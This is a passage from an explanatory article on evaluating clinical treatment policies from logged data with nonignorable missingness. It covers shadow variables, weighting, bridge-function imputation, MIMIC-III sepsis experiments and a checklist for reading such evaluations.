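Doubling the data left the bias of the complete-case estimate almost unchanged, but the coverage of its intervals fell from 90.4% to 82.0%. The standard deviation of the estimates across logs fell from 0.823 to 0.587, so the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. If that trend continued, only about 9% of intervals would contain the true value at 10,000 trajectories. When dropout depended about half as strongly on the reward, the bias with 1,000 trajectories was about half as large, at −0.307, and coverage was 92%.

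Parametric weighting used the correct formula for dropout and estimated only its coefficients. The semi-parametric version leaves part of the formula unspecified and did about as well, but it too needs a valid shadow variable.

### Sepsis patients who go home

The most common test of these methods on real data uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Wang and colleagues used its patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and followed each for up to 48 hours in four-hour steps. About 72% of the patients had incomplete trajectories because they left intensive care early or died. The reward rises when a patient's organ failure score and blood lactate fall.

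Nobody knows the true value of a policy on these records, so Wang and colleagues also built a test with a known reference. They took 4,490 complete trajectories and removed the ends of some according to a rule of their own. Under that rule, a patient with good breathing and heart rate has a 31% chance of dropping out at each step if the next reading will show full or nearly full consciousness, and 9% otherwise. The shadow variable is the previous consciousness score. They evaluated the doctors' usual policy and three learned ones, including a deep Q-network, which estimates Q with a neural network:

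| Policy | Complete trajectories | Artificial dropout, uncorrected | Artificial dropout, weighted | Original records, uncorrected | Original records, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' policy | 1.075 | 0.504 | 0.988 | 2.356 | 2.377 |
| Deep Q-network | 2.160 | 1.437 | 2.227 | 4.459 | 4.542 |
| Dueling deep Q-network | 2.368 | 1.672 | 2.450 | 4.823 | 4.925 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 2.085 | 1.403 | 2.147 | 5.002 | 5.115 |

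With artificial dropout, the uncorrected estimate of the deep Q-network's value was a third too low, and weighting brought it to within 0.07 of the reference. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the dropout rule had the form that the estimator assumes and there was only one artificial data set. The uncorrected interval, from 0.01 to 2.86, also contained the reference value, so this test, unlike the simulation, cannot show poor coverage.

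On the original records, weighting raised the deep Q-network's value by only 0.083, about a sixth of its standard error. This may be because early discharge depended little on the unseen next state, given the recorded state. The previous consciousness score may also have been a poor shadow variable. A doctor might discharge someone who has been alert for eight hours but keep someone who woke up an hour ago, in which case the earlier score would affect discharge directly. We cannot tell from the records which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis when the choice of shadow variable is in doubt.

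Weighting did not change the ranking of the four policies on either set of records, so someone who only had to choose among them would have made the same choice without it. Using the unweighted estimates would have mattered more to a hospital that required a policy to reach a fixed value before using it.

### The next state as a shadow variable

Sometimes only the reward is missing. For example, a patient may skip a quality-of-life questionnaire, but the hospital still has the next day's blood tests. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use that next state as the shadow variable, so the analyst need not find another. They assume that, given the present state, the action and the reward, the next state is independent of whether the reward was logged.

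Their method replaces each missing reward with the value of a *bridge function* b, which depends on the state, the action and the next state. It must satisfy

E[b(Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₊₁) | Rₜ, Sₜ, Aₜ] = Rₜ

so that among steps with the same true reward, the imputed values average to that reward. The analyst can learn b from the steps with recorded rewards, because by assumption the next state follows a given reward in the same way whether or not the log contains the reward.

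For a fixed state and action, suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the next state is good or bad. A good state follows reward 1 with probability 0.8 and reward 0 with probability 0.3. Let g be the imputed reward before a good next state and d the one before a bad next state. Then

0.8g + 0.2d = 1

0.3g + 0.7d = 0

which gives g = 1.4 and d = −0.6. Neither is a possible reward, but they average correctly. Suppose 500 steps have reward 1 and 500 have reward 0, and the log contains 450 of the 1s but only 150 of the 0s. The recorded rewards average 0.75 instead of 0.5. Of the 400 steps without a reward, 0.8 × 50 + 0.3 × 350 = 145 lead to a good state and 255 to a bad one. The imputed rewards add up to 145 × 1.4 − 255 × 0.6 = 50, which is the number of missing 1s. With the 450 recorded ones, the average over all 1,000 steps is 0.5.

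Ordinary imputation would use the recorded cases to predict each missing reward from its next state. Those cases contain too many rewards of 1, so the estimate would be 0.70. A bridge function avoids this bias because it relies on how next states follow rewards, which the missingness doesn't change. However, its imputed rewards are only useful for computing averages, and a planner cannot use a value of 1.4 to determine what happened on a particular step.

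### A weak shadow variable

If a good next state follows reward 1 with probability 0.51 and reward 0 with probability 0.49, the same equations give g = 25.5 and d = −24.5. In theory, these values still average to the true reward, but their standard deviation around it is about 25, up from less than 1. Reaching the same precision takes roughly 700 to 1,000 times as many missing rewards.

The analyst also has to estimate the two probabilities. With 1,000 recorded rewards of each kind, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.022, which is larger than the true difference of 0.02. The estimated difference could easily be negative, which would give the imputed rewards the wrong signs. Wei and colleagues' error bound for the policy's value includes a factor for this instability and grows with the square of the number of steps.

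The next state must also be detailed enough. *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024) explains intuitively that the shadow variable must vary as much as the missing one. With finitely many values, Wei and colleagues guarantee that a bridge function exists if the table of next-state probabilities has rank equal to the number of possible rewards. Two next states are therefore not generally enough for three rewards. With three next states and two rewards, many bridge functions fit, but they all give the same average reward. *Inference on Strongly Identified Functionals of Weakly Identified Functions* (2022) studies the general case in which the data determine an average but not the function used to compute it.

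### Simulations and 13,943 patients

Wei and colleagues combine the imputed rewards with *fitted Q-evaluation*, which starts at the last step and works backwards, using regression to estimate the value of each state and action. In simulations with 64 to 2,048 trajectories of eight steps, their method had the smallest error at every sample size, whether 20%, 40% or 80% of the rewards were missing. Its error kept falling as the number of trajectories grew, while the errors of weighting and of using only recorded rewards levelled off.

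The methods differed more on longer trajectories. At 16 steps with 40% of rewards missing, the squared error was below about 1 for the bridge method and above 100 for weighting. The error for ordinary imputation passed 100 million at 32 steps with only 20% of rewards missing, because each step's error entered the next regression. With a simpler, linear reward, ordinary imputation was competitive even with 80% missing. The weighting method was adapted from an estimator that Wang and colleagues designed for runs that stop, so these results do not measure how well the original estimator performs on that problem.

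For a test on real records, Wei and colleagues took 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and followed each for ten four-hour steps. The reward is the fall in the patient's organ failure score. All the rewards were available, so the researchers removed 20% to 80% of them, mostly where patients had got worse. The policy under evaluation lowers the recommended doses after a missing reward. Its reference value, which uses all the rewards, therefore changes with the share removed:

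| Rewards removed | Reference | Bridge function | Weighting | Recorded rewards only | Ordinary imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

The bridge function was the best method throughout and very accurate at 20%. At 80%, it estimated the policy's value at 4.98, more than double the true value of 2.32. Its standard error was only 0.03, so an interval of two standard errors either side would run from 4.92 to 5.04. The standard error measures how much the estimates vary between patients in the test set. It leaves out errors in the fitted models, which affect the estimates for all patients.

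The test is also easier than most real problems because the recorded state includes the organ failure score. An analyst could recover every missing reward exactly by subtracting the next score from the present one, and that subtraction is a valid bridge function. The errors that appear when many rewards are missing therefore come from the fitting, perhaps because few deteriorations were left to learn from. A questionnaire score would be harder to infer from blood tests.

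### When a missing outcome changes the treatment

The next state stops being a valid shadow variable if failure to record the reward affects that state. In the 1,000 steps above, a nurse might check on the patient before the next reading whenever an outcome is missing. If this raises the chance of a good next state on those steps from 0.8 to 0.9 after reward 1, and from 0.3 to 0.5 after reward 0, the 400 missing rewards now precede 220 good states and 180 bad ones. The recorded steps have not changed, so the analyst still imputes 1.4 before a good state and −0.6 before a bad one. The estimate becomes 0.65 instead of 0.5, because the method attributes the improvement from the nurse's visits to higher missing rewards.

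If staff instead lower the dose when an outcome is missing, the chances of a good next state might fall to 0.6 and 0.1. The estimate is then 0.34, which is too low rather than too high. This violation of the assumption can be detected from the log. If the assumption held, the share of good next states after a missing reward would lie between 0.3 and 0.8, whatever the missing rewards were. With the lower dose, the share is 65 in 400, or about 0.16, which contradicts the assumption. With the nurse's visits, it is 0.55, which is within the range, so this check doesn't detect the problem.

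Wei and colleagues assume that the doctors who produced the log did not respond to missing rewards. If doctors do respond, but only after the next state is recorded, that state can still serve as the shadow variable. Later states cannot, unless the analysis accounts for the changed treatment. This limits Wei and colleagues' suggestion of using several future states to get more information about a missing reward. With four-hour steps, however, staff have plenty of time to respond before the next state is recorded.

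Treatment may also depend on whether a measurement is fresh. Pirondini, Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of longitudinal treatment strategies*, consider records that carry the last value forward until someone takes a new one. Two patients may have the same lactate value on file, one from this hour and one from last night, but their true levels may differ, and so may the doctor's response. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same value on file mixes the two situations. Pirondini and colleagues show in simulations that ignoring this can bias the estimated effect of a treatment, and they adjust for an indicator of whether each value is new. Wang and colleagues also carried old values forward in their sepsis records, but their 14 state variables include no such indicator.

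*Longitudinal causal inference under informative missingness using the self-censoring model* (Díaz, 2026) treats a case where the next state is clearly unsuitable as a shadow variable. A doctor can change a prescription only when the patient comes in, so a missed visit hides the patient's health and leaves the old prescription in force, which affects later health. Díaz instead uses the treatment before the visit as the shadow variable. This assumes that the treatment is independent of whether the patient comes in, given the recorded history and the patient's present health. The assumption fails if a drug causes addiction or side effects that bring patients back and the health variables do not include these. A yes-or-no treatment variable may also carry too little information about the patient's health. Doses and other drugs add information, but each must satisfy the same assumption.

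### A checklist for reading an evaluation

1. *Which part of the log is missing?* Weighting as Wang and colleagues use it is for runs that stop, and Wei and colleagues' bridge function is for missing rewards. Missing parts of the state need another method. *Robust estimation of optimal dynamic treatment regimes with nonignorable missing covariates* (2025) treats heart rates that staff did not record because they seemed unremarkable, and assumes that later outcomes had no direct effect on the gaps.

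2. *What did the analysts remove or fill in first?* Wei and colleagues kept only patients with at least ten recorded steps, which excludes anyone who died or went home sooner. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses 19,611 sepsis patients from the same database and fills their missing values from similar records. "Complete" data may already contain an assumption of MAR.

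3. *How does the evaluation count deaths?* A dead patient has no later health score to recover. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) separates patients who died from survivors whose outcome is missing. Wang and colleagues left out deaths within the 48 hours, so their values say little about a policy's effect on survival.

4. *Which outcomes are more likely to go missing?* If they are the bad ones, the uncorrected value is probably too high. The reader should compare the likely size of this bias with the claimed advantage of the new policy.

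5. *Is there a shadow variable, and how strong is it?* The evaluation should explain why the variable has no direct link to the gaps, and show how well it predicts the recorded outcomes. Very large weights, or imputed rewards far outside the possible range, suggest that it is weak.

6. *Did anyone act on the gaps?* The reader should ask what staff or software did when a value was missing, and whether they did it before the next recorded state.

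7. *What does the interval include?* It should cover uncertainty in the dropout model or the bridge function as well as variation between runs. Even then it assumes that the shadow variable is valid, so the evaluation should also report how far that assumption could fail before the preferred policy changed.

8. *Who created the gaps in the validation?* Success on gaps that the researchers made with their own formula shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. It is not evidence that they hold in the original log.

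9. *Will the new policy change what goes missing?* *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) checked this in a field trial of a tool for allocating medicines. The tool had no significant effect on the rate of missing data, and among products whose rates did not differ significantly between the two groups, consumption still rose by 18%. Equal rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because two policies can lose the same number of outcomes and lose different ones.
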